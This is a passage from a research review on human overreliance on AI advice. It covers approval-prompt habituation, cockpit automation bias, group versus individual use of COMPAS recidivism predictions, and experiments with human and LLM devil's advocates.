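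Shaw and Nave changed the reward and the feedback together, so their experiment can't separate the two effects. In the earlier maze studies, a larger bonus alone reduced overreliance. But in Shaw and Nave's experiment, people also saw from the feedback, puzzle by puzzle, that the chatbot was often wrong. Few employers could give such feedback, because an organisation that already knew the answer would not need the advice, and a doctor or an analyst may wait months to learn whether a decision was right.

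Shaw instead advises people who want to protect their skills or critical thinking to form an answer first and then use AI to challenge it (quoted in Dolan, 2026, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*). The three experiments did not test that procedure, and the studies of face matching and medical diagnosis found little evidence that it raises accuracy.

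### Prompts that people see many times a day

Participants in the plan experiment reviewed five plans in about an hour. An office worker might see that many every morning for a year, and could learn to click through the questions without reading them. Psychologists call this habituation, a weakening response to a repeated stimulus. The best evidence on it comes from computer security.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, used brain scans and eye tracking to measure people's attention to warnings over a five-day working week. Attention declined with repetition and recovered only partly between days. They then ran a three-week field experiment on the permission prompts that appear when someone installs a phone app. People heeded the prompts less over time, but the decline was much smaller when the prompts' appearance kept changing.

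Some warnings still work when people see them repeatedly. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined more than 25 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious sites and a quarter of Chrome's, but 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. They were surely right to dismiss some of the connection warnings, which often appear on harmless sites, so a high dismissal rate isn't a measure of overreliance.

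Approval prompts from AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, pose the same problem. If an agent asks permission 50 times a day and one request in a thousand is harmful, someone who approves everything will make a mistake only once every 20 days on average, and in the meantime will come to see checking as a waste of time. Changing the look of the prompt may slow that learning, but it doesn't reduce the number of harmless requests. Asking only about riskier actions would remove many of them and make each remaining prompt more worth reading, provided the software can tell which actions are riskier.

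## Groups and individuals given the same AI advice: cockpit crews and recidivism predictions

An office worker who approves an AI agent's requests out of habit might do less damage if a colleague also reviewed them. Many important decisions already involve more than one person. Airliners carry two pilots, and juries and admissions committees decide together. A second person gives the group another chance to notice the AI's mistakes. But each member may also check less because the other is there, and a group that can't agree may settle the matter by following the AI's recommendation.

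### Two-person crews in a flight simulator

Aviation psychologists studied this question as automation took over more of the work in cockpits. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published *Automation bias and errors*, an experiment on whether two-person crews avoid automation errors that people make alone. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, described the experiment in more detail, along with a study of students working alone.

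In both studies, students flew a simplified aircraft on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges, and they had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge entered its red zone. An automated aid announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers set it up to miss six events and to give six instructions that contradicted the gauges or the map. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right, so they could have caught every error by checking them.

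Among students working alone, those with the aid missed 41% of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 3%. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. They still handled 89 of the 100 events in the session correctly, compared with 84 for students without it, because the aid was right about most of them.

For the crew experiment, the researchers recruited 144 students. Forty-eight worked alone and the rest formed 48 crews of two. In each crew, the pilot flew the aircraft and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the display while doing two-digit multiplications, a stand-in for navigation and radio work. Both were responsible for noticing events.

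Having a co-pilot made no detectable difference. Averaged over solo students and crews, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31%) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions (54%). These are the errors of omission and commission that Romeo and Conti describe, and the 54% is an overreliance rate.

Two people who checked independently should have done much better than one. If each misses 31% of the unannounced events, both would miss only about 10% of them. For wrong instructions, the error rate would fall from 54% to about 29%. A rough calculation from the spread of the scores suggests that the experiment would probably have detected an improvement of one event in six, and independent checking should have produced a larger improvement than that.

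Skitka discusses social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when others share the task. In one earlier experiment, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone. The set-up may also have limited what a co-pilot could contribute. An abnormal gauge reading returned to normal after ten seconds, so a co-pilot busy with arithmetic had only that long to notice it and alert the pilot.

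Training helped more than a second person did. Some students learned that they could check the aid's instructions, some learned that they must, and others learned about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. Those who learned about the errors followed 43% of the wrong instructions, compared with 64% for those told they could check and 55% for those told they must. The training had no effect on missed events, and adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen had no effect on either kind of error. Skitka does not report how often the trained students ignored correct instructions, so they may simply have become warier of the aid.

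A parallel NASA study used professional crews instead of students, and the crews made the same kinds of error. But every crew had two members, so the study couldn't show whether a pilot flying alone would have made more errors.

### Predicting reoffending alone or by consensus

A co-pilot who doubts an instruction can point to a gauge, but members of a group often have no evidence that decisive and have to persuade each other. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied one such task, predicting whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years, in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*

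The advice came from COMPAS, a commercial tool that several US states have used to assess defendants. It gives each defendant a risk score from 1 to 10, and the researchers turned scores of 5 or more into the prediction "will reoffend". The defendants were real people from Broward County, Florida, whose later records showed whether each prediction was right. Participants saw eight facts about each one, including age, race, criminal history and current charge.

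The participants were US crowd workers with no particular expertise. They began with eight practice cases, learning after each whether the defendant had reoffended. COMPAS was right on 62.5% of these and the average participant on 63.1%, so participants had little reason to think the tool was more accurate than they were. They then judged six scored cases without feedback, earning a bonus of 40 cents for each right answer.

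Some people did the scored cases alone. Others joined groups intended to have three members, discussed each case in a chat window and could not move on until everyone in the group had chosen the same answer. Because some members dropped out or stopped responding, 43 of the 92 groups had only two people. Everyone saw the AI's prediction from the start.

| | Individuals (93) | Groups (92) |
|---|---|---|
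| Followed the AI, all cases | 60% | 73% |
| Overreliance | 53% | 68% |
| Underreliance | 37% | 24% |
| Accuracy | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed the AI more than individuals did overall. Their acceptance rate was 13 points higher when the AI was right and 15 points higher when it was wrong. All three differences in reliance were statistically significant. The difference in accuracy was not significant, and its margin of error, roughly calculated, runs from groups being 4 points less accurate to 9 points more accurate.

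Neither individuals nor groups were good at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Individuals accepted right predictions 10 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and groups 8 points more often. Discussion made people more trusting but not more selective, whereas some forcing functions seem to make people doubt right and wrong advice alike.

Some of the overreliance in both conditions was coincidence, because people sometimes make the same errors as the tool without seeing its advice. In a pilot study, people who judged the scored cases without AI were right 47.5% of the time and matched the tool's prediction 42.3% of the time. The tool was right on 56.7% of those cases, so these figures imply that people without advice would have made about 44% of its errors anyway. Seeing the advice therefore added perhaps 9 points for individuals and 24 for groups. The figure for groups is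 less certain because no groups discussed the cases without AI, and discussion alone might have changed their errors.

### When following the AI more pays off

Whether the groups' extra trust is an advantage depends on how often the AI is right. By the accuracy formula, individuals with these rates score 0.63*p* + 0.47(1 − *p*), where *p* is the AI's accuracy, and groups score 0.76*p* + 0.32(1 − *p*). Groups come out ahead when:

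0.13*p* > 0.15(1 − *p*)

That requires an AI that is right more than about 54% of the time. COMPAS was right on 56.7% of the scored cases, just above this break-even point, which explains why large changes in reliance had little effect on accuracy.

The second row of the table describes an AI like the one in the experiment. The other rows are extrapolations that apply the same rates to different AIs.

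| AI accuracy | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 54% |
| 56.7% | 56% | 57% |
| 80% | 60% | 67% |
| 90% | 61% | 72% |

(The second row differs slightly from the observed accuracies because the researchers averaged each rate over people or groups, who saw different cases.)

The seven-point advantage when the AI is 80% accurate would probably be smaller in practice. People who saw that level of accuracy in the practice round would follow the AI more often when working alone, so joining a group would increase their trust less. Even 67% is 13 points below what anyone could score by accepting every recommendation. If groups do better because they defer to the AI more, an organisation could get the same benefit by asking one person to defer more, rather than using about two and a half people per decision, as the experiment's groups did.

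At the AI's accuracy in the experiment, groups followed between six and seven more wrong predictions per hundred cases than individuals did, and rejected about seven fewer right ones. Few people would consider these errors equally bad in a criminal court. Someone who considered following a wrong prediction even 15% worse than rejecting a right one would prefer individuals to groups. If the AI were right 80% of the time, they would have to consider it about three and a half times as bad to prefer individuals.

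### The AI as opening position and tiebreaker

Chiang and colleagues read the groups' chats to find out how the advice entered the discussion. They found possible explanations for the extra reliance, but they don't report how often each pattern occurred, so we can't tell how much each explanation contributed.

Many groups began by discussing the AI's prediction. One member would say they agreed with it, or summarise the case and add the AI's prediction, and the others would argue for or against that position. The interface encouraged this, because every chat opened with a message from a "risk analysis bot" stating the prediction. Individuals also saw the prediction from the start, so they could have anchored on it just as easily. A group might strengthen this effect if all its members anchor on the prediction, or weaken it if one of them disagrees.

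Members also used the prediction to support opinions they already held. One argued that a woman would not reoffend because she had stayed out of trouble for 42 years, then added that the machine agreed. To listeners, this makes the AI seem like another vote for that opinion. Some members reposted the prediction during the discussion. Chiang and colleagues suggest that others may have seen these members as defending the AI's authority and felt pressure to agree.

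When members could not agree, some went with the AI's prediction. In one group, a member thought that a 33-year-old charged with stealing a car might reoffend, and another thought he would not. A third then wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." The first member, who had been unsure all along, said they would go along with the others. The group needed a unanimous answer to continue, and the AI's prediction was easy to agree on, though nobody had given a reason to think it was right about this man.

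Tiebreaking alone could account for most of the difference between groups and individuals. Suppose each member of a group leans towards the AI's answer as often as people working alone accepted it, groups of three go with the majority, and divided pairs go with the AI. Given the experiment's mix of pairs and threes, groups would follow 65% of wrong predictions and 77% of right ones. The actual figures were 68% and 76%. This is only an illustration, since it assumes that every case is equally difficult and that members' opinions are independent. In the experiment, groups of three also used the AI as a tiebreaker. Anchoring could have produced similar numbers.

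If the explanation is right, a group's rule for handling disagreement matters more than its size. A disagreement shows that someone has doubts about a case, and the group loses that information if it lets the AI's answer settle the matter. An organisation could instead send disputed cases to someone who has not seen the AI's answer, or have a second checker judge every case without conferring.

The chats also include groups that rejected the advice. In one group, a member began by saying that the case could go either way and that the machine predicted reoffending. Another disagreed because this was only the person's second offence and the first had been as a juvenile, and the rest quickly agreed. Chiang and colleagues conjecture that groups accept the AI's prediction when members have weak, conflicting opinions, and reject it when one member has a strong opinion against it. Appointing a devil's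 advocate would ensure that someone objected, but the objection might be weak.

### Groups whose members think differently

A group is more likely to contain a dissenter if its members approach the problem differently. Chiang and colleagues could explore this because everyone had judged eight defendants without AI a few days earlier. The defendants' profiles were nearly identical except for race and whether the charge was a felony or a less serious misdemeanour. The researchers used each person's answers to calculate how much, and in which direction, those two facts affected their predictions. They called a group highly diverse if even its two most similar members tended to weigh the facts in opposing ways.

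Highly diverse groups followed the AI 60% of the time, the same as individuals, while the other groups followed it 75% of the time. But the highly diverse groups were not reliably more accurate. Diversity seems to have reduced reliance in general, just as being in a group increased it.

Only 13 groups were highly diverse, compared with 79 that were not, and Chiang and colleagues warn against reading much into the result. The definition may also have confounded diversity with group size. A pair counts as diverse if its two members differ, but in a group of three, all three pairings have to differ, which happens much less often by chance. The diverse groups may have been mostly groups of three that had lost a member and become pairs.

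### Confidence, fairness and credit

After each scored case, participants rated their confidence in the final answer from 1 to 5. When they had correctly rejected a wrong AI prediction, group members averaged 4.09 and individuals 3.81. Their confidence did not differ reliably in other situations, such as when they had wrongly rejected a correct prediction. Chiang and colleagues see this as a possible advantage of groups, because confidence is most useful when the answer is right.

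The comparison does not cover the same cases, though, because individuals rejected 47% of the wrong predictions and groups rejected 32%. If groups rejected a prediction mainly when the error was obvious to someone, they may have been more confident because those cases were easier. Agreeing on an answer could also make each group member more confident, whether or not the answer is right.

The researchers also compared accuracy for Black and white defendants, because COMPAS has a known racial bias. Among defendants in the scored cases who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending for 44.4% of Black defendants and 11.1% of white defendants. One would expect groups that followed it more to make less fair decisions.

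By at least one measure, the accuracy gap between Black and white defendants was smaller for groups than for individuals. Individuals predicted correctly for 48.4% of Black defendants, 14 points below their accuracy for white defendants. Groups predicted correctly for 56.9% of Black defendants and 58.7% of white defendants, a statistically significant narrowing of the gap. Most of the narrowing came from higher accuracy for Black defendants, and the rest came from groups being about 4 points less accurate than individuals for white defendants.

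Groups and individuals did not differ reliably on other measures of fairness. Both were about 8 or 9 points more likely to predict reoffending for Black defendants than for white ones, although the researchers had chosen cases in which the true rates were equal. Both also made more false predictions of reoffending about Black defendants, by 12 points in groups and 19 among individuals. Because only one of several measures showed a significant difference, the fairness finding needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

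At the end, participants saw whether each answer had been right and divided the credit or blame between themselves, the AI and any teammates. After right answers, group members gave the AI a slightly larger share of the credit than individuals did, allowing for the number of parties involved, and gave themselves a smaller one. After wrong answers, group members and individuals did not reliably differ in how much they blamed themselves or the AI, which doesn't suggest that being in a group made people feel less responsible for mistakes.

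### People who could not be grouped

Assignment to the group and individual conditions was not fully random. People assigned to a group waited in an online lobby for others to arrive, and anyone who waited more than five minutes did the cases alone. This accounted for 22 of the 93 people in the individual condition. They may have differed from the others, and the wait may have annoyed them or made them hurry.

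This is unlikely to explain the whole difference in reliance. If the 71 people originally assigned to work alone had followed the AI 73% of the time, as groups did, the 22 who joined them would have had to follow it only 18% of the time to bring the average down to 60%. Chiang and colleagues also found no significant difference in accuracy or reliance between the two conditions during the practice cases.

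Dropout may also have distorted the results. The system removed group members who did nothing for two minutes, so the groups kept their more active members, but nobody monitored the individuals in the same way. The groups also consisted of anonymous strangers who met once, typed rather than talked and had no expertise in criminal justice. A parole board whose members know each other's strengths might handle disagreement and advice differently.

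### Students who solved puzzles together

In an experiment with logic puzzles, groups seemed to resist wrong advice better than individuals. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues had master's students solve 19 multiple-choice puzzles in person, with advice from a simulated chatbot that gave a reason for each answer. The chatbot was right on 13 puzzles (68%), including the first nine, to build up trust.

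Everyone began each puzzle by answering privately within a minute. The next two minutes went differently in each condition:

- **Individuals** saw the chatbot's answer and chose a final one.
- **AI-first groups** of four saw the chatbot's answer, then discussed it and agreed on a final one.
- **Group-first groups** of four discussed the puzzle for a minute and recorded a joint answer, then saw the chatbot's and had another minute to settle on a final one.

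The chatbot got 68% of the puzzles right, and the 22 individuals got 69%. AI-first groups got 79% and group-first groups 75%. Natali and colleagues compared each of these scores with the chatbot's and found no reliable difference. Pooling the groups gives about 77%, eight points above the individuals. A rough calculation puts that gap just short of statistical significance, even if every answer is treated as independent, which is a generous assumption with so few groups. The paper reports six groups, but its statistics fit seven, three AI-first and four group-first.

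The study measured automation bias by counting how often people gave up a right answer for the chatbot's wrong one. Groups did this less often than individuals, but the two did not reliably differ in how often they kept a wrong answer when the chatbot was right. If both results hold, groups are misled less by wrong advice without losing more of the benefit of correct advice.

One possible explanation for the contrast with the COMPAS experiment is that people can demonstrate the answer to a puzzle. A student who spots the pattern can show it to the other three. No member of a COMPAS group could demonstrate that a defendant would not reoffend, so an unsure majority had less reason to give way to the one person who was right.

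Everyone in the puzzle groups had also answered privately before seeing any advice, so each member had a position to bring to the discussion. The COMPAS groups could start from the AI's position instead. The experiments also used different measures, and only the COMPAS rate includes mistakes that people would have made without the AI.

In Natali and colleagues' study, group-first groups improved more in the minute when they received the chatbot's advice than in the minute of discussion before it. Combining the members' private answers, weighted by confidence, gave the right answer 50% of the time. A minute of discussion raised this to 58%, and the next minute, with the chatbot's advice, raised it to 75%. The groups also kept talking during that last minute, so the advice may not account for the whole 17-point gain. Even so, these results are evidence against the paper's conclusion that discussion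 with peers still appears to be the most powerful way to improve performance.

Group-first groups were less likely than AI-first groups to switch to the chatbot's wrong answers, but more likely to keep their own wrong answers. The radiologists who hardly changed their first answers were similarly reluctant to use advice. Groups may find it even harder than individuals to revise an answer, because their members have just agreed on it in front of each other. But the group-first groups had one minute to consider the advice, while the others had two, so the experiment can't separate the effect of committing early from that of having less time.

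### Teams of experts

The crowd workers and students in these experiments had little relevant expertise. A team of doctors might have more reason to reject an AI's advice, but might also have a senior member whom nobody contradicts. Research on expert teams is moving towards more realistic settings. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a physical simulation of an intensive care unit where researchers used eye tracking and estimated how well clinicians could spot unsafe treatment recommendations from an AI. The simulation also let them study how clinicians interacted with one another over the AI's advice. The usual overreliance rate requires a known right answer, which many treatment decisions don't have. Judging whether a recommendation is unsafe avoids this problem.

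In *Competent but Rigid*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) gave an AI a formal vote. Ten pairs of English teachers in China each formed a committee with an AI to rank three student essays. The teachers and the AI scored the essays separately, presented their rankings in random order, questioned each other for up to 15 minutes and then voted. A machine-learning model produced the AI's scores and explanations, and a hidden researcher decided, within fixed rules, when the AI spoke.

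The committee followed the majority for each place in the ranking. If the two teachers disagreed, the AI could decide the result by siding with one of them. The voting rule gave the AI this tiebreaking role, whereas groups in the COMPAS experiment chose to use it that way. The procedure did protect the teachers' first judgements, because they had to read and rank the essays before hearing anyone else's view.

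The teachers valued the AI's opinion and thought it could make the result more objective, but it played a secondary part in practice because it could not process their arguments or follow the discussion as it developed. Language models have since become much better at conversation, so a current AI might play a larger part. In early trials of the system, students had complained that its blunt conclusions sounded like a "reference answer", and the designers made its wording more tentative when the model's confidence was low. The study was qualitative and did not measure how often the teachers followed right or wrong advice.

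## Devil's advocates in groups that use AI advice

In the COMPAS experiment, groups accepted more of the AI's wrong predictions than individuals did, but one member's objection was sometimes enough to turn a group against a prediction. A group can make sure that someone objects by using a devil's advocate, a person or program assigned to argue against a recommendation or majority view, whatever they believe. The name comes from the Catholic Church, which for almost four centuries had an official argue against each candidate for sainthood.

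### Assigned and sincere dissent

Research on human groups supports the general idea but casts doubt on assigning someone the role. According to a summary by De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not.

Schwenk's result doesn't show whether an assigned objection works as well as a real one. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth ran two experiments on this question and describes them in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, groups of four discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. The participants all favoured a low sum. Nemeth's team had scripted the messages they saw from the others, and in some groups one of these supposed members argued for a high sum. Some participants thought this was the member's real opinion,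 while others read the same arguments but knew the experimenter had asked for them.

After facing sincere dissent, people listed more thoughts of their own and weighed both sides, whereas people who faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts in favour of the position they already held.

In the second experiment, reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), groups discussed a management problem and then suggested solutions. In one version, everyone knew that the devil's advocate believed the position the experimenter had asked her to argue. Even this advocate did not significantly increase the number or quality of solutions, but a sincere dissenter with the same script did.

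Listeners have a rational reason to discount assigned dissent. An advocate who objects to every recommendation objects just as often when the recommendation is right, so the objection itself isn't evidence of a mistake, and listeners can learn only from the arguments. Sincere dissenters and independent advisers object to only some recommendations, so their objections can be evidence. But this reasoning can't explain the second experiment, where everyone knew what the advocate believed. Nemeth suggests that people respond differently to someone playing a role, partly because they can't hope to change that person's mind.

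Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports that, among 201 employees and managers, putting people who disagreed into the same group of three prevented this better than using a devil's advocate did.

These three experiments show that assigned dissent stimulates less thinking and searching than genuine dissent. None of them measured whether people reached a right answer, so this difference may or may not lead to worse decisions.

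### Setting a language model against the AI

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, had a language model play devil's advocate. People in this role may worry about being accepted by the group, and using a model avoids this problem. The researchers also hoped that a model could present its opposing views as genuine. But they told participants that a devil's advocate would join the discussion, so participants could tell that its dissent was assigned.

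The task was again to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years. The 350 participants formed 120 groups, each of which started with three members. For each of eight defendants, members made a prediction alone, saw the AI's prediction, discussed the case in a chat window and then made a final prediction. The majority's final prediction became the group's decision.

To make the AI less accurate for one group, the researchers left Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier adult offences out of its training data. In tests, it was right 66% of the time overall and 48% of the time for that group.

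The AI was less accurate on the groups' cases than those figures suggest. The cases came from a pool of 32 defendants, and the AI was right about 18 of them (56%), including three of the eight from the missing type. In the practice round, which included no defendants of that type, participants had seen it get six out of eight right.

Twenty-four groups had no advocate. The others had one based on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and the researchers varied two things:

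- **Target:** the advocate argued either against the AI's prediction or against the majority of the members' first predictions.
- **Involvement:** the advocate either posted three short critical questions at the start or took part throughout.

The interactive version read each message as it arrived. The model replied only when a member was analysing the case and agreed with the position under attack, and it challenged the member's reasoning in a sentence or two.

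Because the task has only two answers, a devil's advocate that argues against the majority and one that argues against the AI defend the same answer when most members start out agreeing with the AI. They differ only when the majority has already rejected the AI's prediction. The advocate that argues against the majority then defends the AI's prediction, and if that prediction is wrong, it pushes the group towards overreliance.

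### A small gain in accuracy

Only the interactive advocate aimed at the AI significantly raised accuracy over having no advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.269 (p = 0.047). A standard deviation measures the spread of right and wrong answers on a single case and can't exceed 50 percentage points, so if the benefit was similar across cases, it was at most about 7 points, or one more right answer in every 15 cases. On the same basis, the interval runs from almost zero to at most about 13 points.

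The experiment is weak evidence that a devil's advocate reduces overreliance, because no version of the advocate significantly reduced acceptance of wrong advice. Chiang and colleagues say that the interactive advocate promoted "appropriate reliance", but their evidence is the gain in accuracy. With two possible answers, accuracy can rise only if groups follow less wrong advice or more right advice. Neither change was reliable for this advocate, so the experiment doesn't show where the gain came from.

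The experiment also doesn't show that the advocates had no effect on overreliance. Each group saw an average of only three or four wrong predictions. By a rough calculation, acceptance of wrong advice would have had to fall by about 14 points for the change to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful improvement. The paper reports reliance only in standardised units, so it doesn't provide the overreliance and underreliance percentages required for the break-even rule.

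The gain in accuracy may be due to chance. The researchers compared each of four advocates with the control group on three outcomes, and one of the twelve comparisons was significant. If no advocate had any effect, twelve comparisons would still produce 0.6 significant results on average. Correcting for just the four accuracy comparisons would lower the significance threshold to about 0.0125.

The conclusion that an advocate must be both interactive and aimed at the AI has even less support. When the researchers compared the four advocates, they found no significant interaction between target and involvement. Advocates aimed at the AI did somewhat better than those aimed at the majority, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.064).

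The paper also reports that interactive advocates reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than opening questions did, a near-significant result (p = 0.063). However, the published averages differ by only 0.04 standard deviations, about two percentage points. A rough calculation from those averages and their spread suggests that a difference this small could easily arise by chance, which is hard to reconcile with the reported p-value.

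Groups needed the most help with the type of defendant missing from the AI's training data, where the AI was usually wrong. The interactive advocate's benefit seemed to come mainly from the other cases, although it was not significant there either (p = 0.069). Chiang and colleagues point out that the model behind the advocate had access to the AI's predictions but not to any information about its training data. It therefore could not identify which predictions deserved the most suspicion.

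The opening questions aimed at the AI appeared to make groups follow correct predictions more often, by 0.2 standard deviations (p = 0.062). If the effect is real, it resembles Nemeth's finding that people respond to a devil's advocate by thinking of reasons why they were right. Three brief objections that nobody defends may be easy to answer, and a group that has answered them may trust the AI more. That would help when the AI is right and do harm when it is wrong.

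The experiment was also an easy test for an advocate that opposes the AI, because doubting the AI indiscriminately does little harm to accuracy when the AI is right only 56% of the time.

### How the groups reacted

Groups with an interactive advocate that challenged the AI's recommendations wrote about 200 more words than groups without an advocate. The extra discussion may have mattered more than the opposition. No group had a neutral chatbot that kept people talking, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

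Without being asked, the interactive advocates also invited particular members to speak, and one reminded a group that a defendant was 21, not a juvenile. A good chairperson could do either without taking a side.

Some of the opening questions were apt, such as "Is the RiskComp model biased against Black defendants?" The researchers had deliberately trained that AI on a skewed sample. Other questions asked about circumstances that the case descriptions didn't include. The interactive advocates sometimes repeated themselves or replied after the conversation had moved on, and some groups decided to ignore them. One member, irritated at being asked to reconsider the case of a man with 19 earlier offences, replied that there was "no time to rethink".

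People who worked with the most successful advocate rated their own performance lowest, at 4.1 out of 5, compared with 4.4 among those who saw only opening questions aimed at the AI. They also rated their teammates' information as less useful than people in groups without an advocate did (3.8 versus 4.4). Other aspects of workload did not differ reliably.

Low self-ratings may reflect more accurate judgment, because the task is hard for anyone. The lower opinion of teammates is more worrying for an organisation whose groups have to keep working together. Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument caused some discord. As in the meal-planning experiment, users' impressions were a poor guide to performance.

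Dropout could have affected all of these comparisons. The analysis covers only people who finished the task in a group of at least two, and the researchers did not collect reasons for leaving. The condition in which an interactive advocate challenged the majority ended up with 17 groups, while each condition in which the advocate challenged the AI had 28.

### A newer model with a wider role

Current models follow a conversation much better than GPT-3.5 and should produce fewer stale or irrelevant objections. The closest follow-up with a newer model is the GPT-5 experiment in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026). Its groups received no AI recommendation to over-rely on, so it isn't a replication.

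In this study, 138 groups of three chose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. Each member had some information that the others lacked, and what each one knew pointed to a different candidate. They had to pool their information to find the best candidate. GPT-5 monitored the chat without access to the candidates' ratings or the right choice. It could summarise the discussion, encourage quiet members or play devil's advocate, and it intervened only when it judged that one of these would help. It was more likely to offer a dissenting view when members agreed quickly and nobody had objected.

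Without the model, 15 of 46 groups (33%) unanimously chose the right candidate. With it, 26 of 46 did (57%), both when the model addressed the whole group and when it wrote to each member privately. The gain is much larger and more convincing than in the 2024 experiment.

The gain can't be attributed to the devil's advocate alone, because nearly everyone also received a summary and the researchers did not test the three kinds of message separately. Part of the gain may also come from more agreement rather than better judgement. A group counted as right only if all three members chose the right candidate, and groups with the model had more than four times the odds of voting unanimously, whether or not they chose the right candidate.

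The package containing a devil's advocate may have produced more agreement because it led members to share private facts that could settle the question. When the model addressed the whole group, members shared an average of 2.3 of these facts about the right candidate, compared with 1.7 without the model. A medical team might benefit in the same way if a nurse knows something that the AI doesn't. The COMPAS groups had no private facts to share, since every member saw the same eight details about each defendant.

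### Groups with a junior member

A group may contain a sincere dissenter who is afraid to speak. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, tested whether an AI dissenter would help such a person. Their 48 Korean participants formed 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". Seniors could decide whether the junior received a quarter of the full payment, so the junior had a reason to keep them happy. (Everyone received the full amount in the end.)

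Each group discussed a promotion and a choice of contractor, once with GPT-4o and once without. The instructions encouraged seniors to prefer the safe option and juniors the ambitious one. About every eight messages, GPT-4o offered a gentle counterargument to the emerging majority view.

Lee and colleagues measured psychological safety (how free people felt to disagree), satisfaction and workload, all on seven-point scales. With the AI dissenter, average satisfaction with the decision rose from 5.3 to 5.9, and among juniors it rose from 4.1 to 5.0. Satisfaction with the process also rose, but psychological safety and workload did not change reliably.

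The decisions had no right answer and the AI made no recommendation, so the study could not measure accuracy or overreliance. People can be satisfied with a bad decision, and in the 2024 experiment the most accurate groups were the least satisfied with their teammates' information.

An AI can also relay a junior member's own objections. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system in which the junior member sends the AI a private message, and the AI rewords it and posts it as its own opinion. The AI also posts counterarguments it generated itself, so the senior members can't tell which ones came from the junior member. This should let the junior member dissent sincerely with the protection that an assigned devil's advocate has.

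Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested this system in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), and it backfired. Juniors' psychological safety averaged 4.3 in ordinary discussions and 3.2 when the AI passed on their views. They also felt more marginalised and less satisfied. Seniors found the messages easy to dismiss, and one said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

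In half of the experiment's 24 groups, the AI only offered its own counterarguments, and juniors in those groups were again more satisfied than without the AI. This probably doesn't independently confirm the 2025 result. The juniors' psychological safety scores with the AI have the same average and spread in both papers, which suggests that the later paper includes the earlier groups.

Across the 24 groups, about 80% of decisions matched the seniors' preference. The AI dissenter may have made disagreement feel more normal, but there is little sign that it changed what groups decided. Relaying messages through an AI is also risky for a team that uses AI advice. If a nurse sincerely doubts the AI's diagnosis, passing that doubt through a chatbot removes the sincerity that seemed to make dissent effective in Nemeth's experiments.

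### Recommender, analyst or devil's advocate

Instead of adding a second AI to oppose the one that gives advice, the advising AI could itself play a different role. *Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared three roles for an AI helping one person: recommending an answer, analysing the options and acting as devil's advocate. It tested each role with a better and a worse AI.

When the AI performed poorly, having it provide analysis could be more effective than having it make a recommendation. We would expect this if people follow recommendations without much checking, because a poor AI's recommendation pulls them towards a wrong answer, while an analysis leaves the choice to them. When the AI is very accurate, withholding its recommendation deprives people of useful information.

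The AI can also support people's own reasoning, a role that *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) compares with recommending. People then don't have to make sense of an independent AI view, but they also lose the chance that the AI will find an answer they would never have considered.

### When the advocate wins the argument

An advocate assigned to oppose the AI argues against its right recommendations as well as its wrong ones. If it is persuasive, it will talk some groups out of right answers. Let *a* be the share of groups accepting wrong advice that it talks out of it, and *b* the share of groups accepting right advice that it talks out of it. With *p*, *o* and *u* as before, and two possible answers, accuracy rises only if:

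(1 − *p*) × *o* × *a* > *p* × (1 − *u*) × *b*

The table applies this to groups that accept advice as often as those in the COMPAS experiment did (68% of wrong predictions and 76% of right ones). The middle column gives the smallest ratio of *a* to *b* at which the advocate does no harm. The last column shows the effect of an advocate that talks a tenth of groups out of the AI's answer, whether that answer is right or wrong.

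| AI accuracy | Break-even ratio of *a* to *b* | Accuracy lost if *a* and *b* are both 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 1.4 | 1 point |
| 80% | 4.5 | 5 points |
| 90% | 10 | 6 points |

With an AI as inaccurate as the one in the 2024 experiment, an advocate's arguments need to be only slightly better when the AI is wrong than when it is right. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the advocate has to be ten times as likely to succeed against wrong advice as against right advice. Making the advocate a better debater helps only if it raises this ratio.

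Current models are very good debaters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and people try to change British participants' views on policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the issues and prepared in advance. The AI shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than they did on a 100-point scale. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

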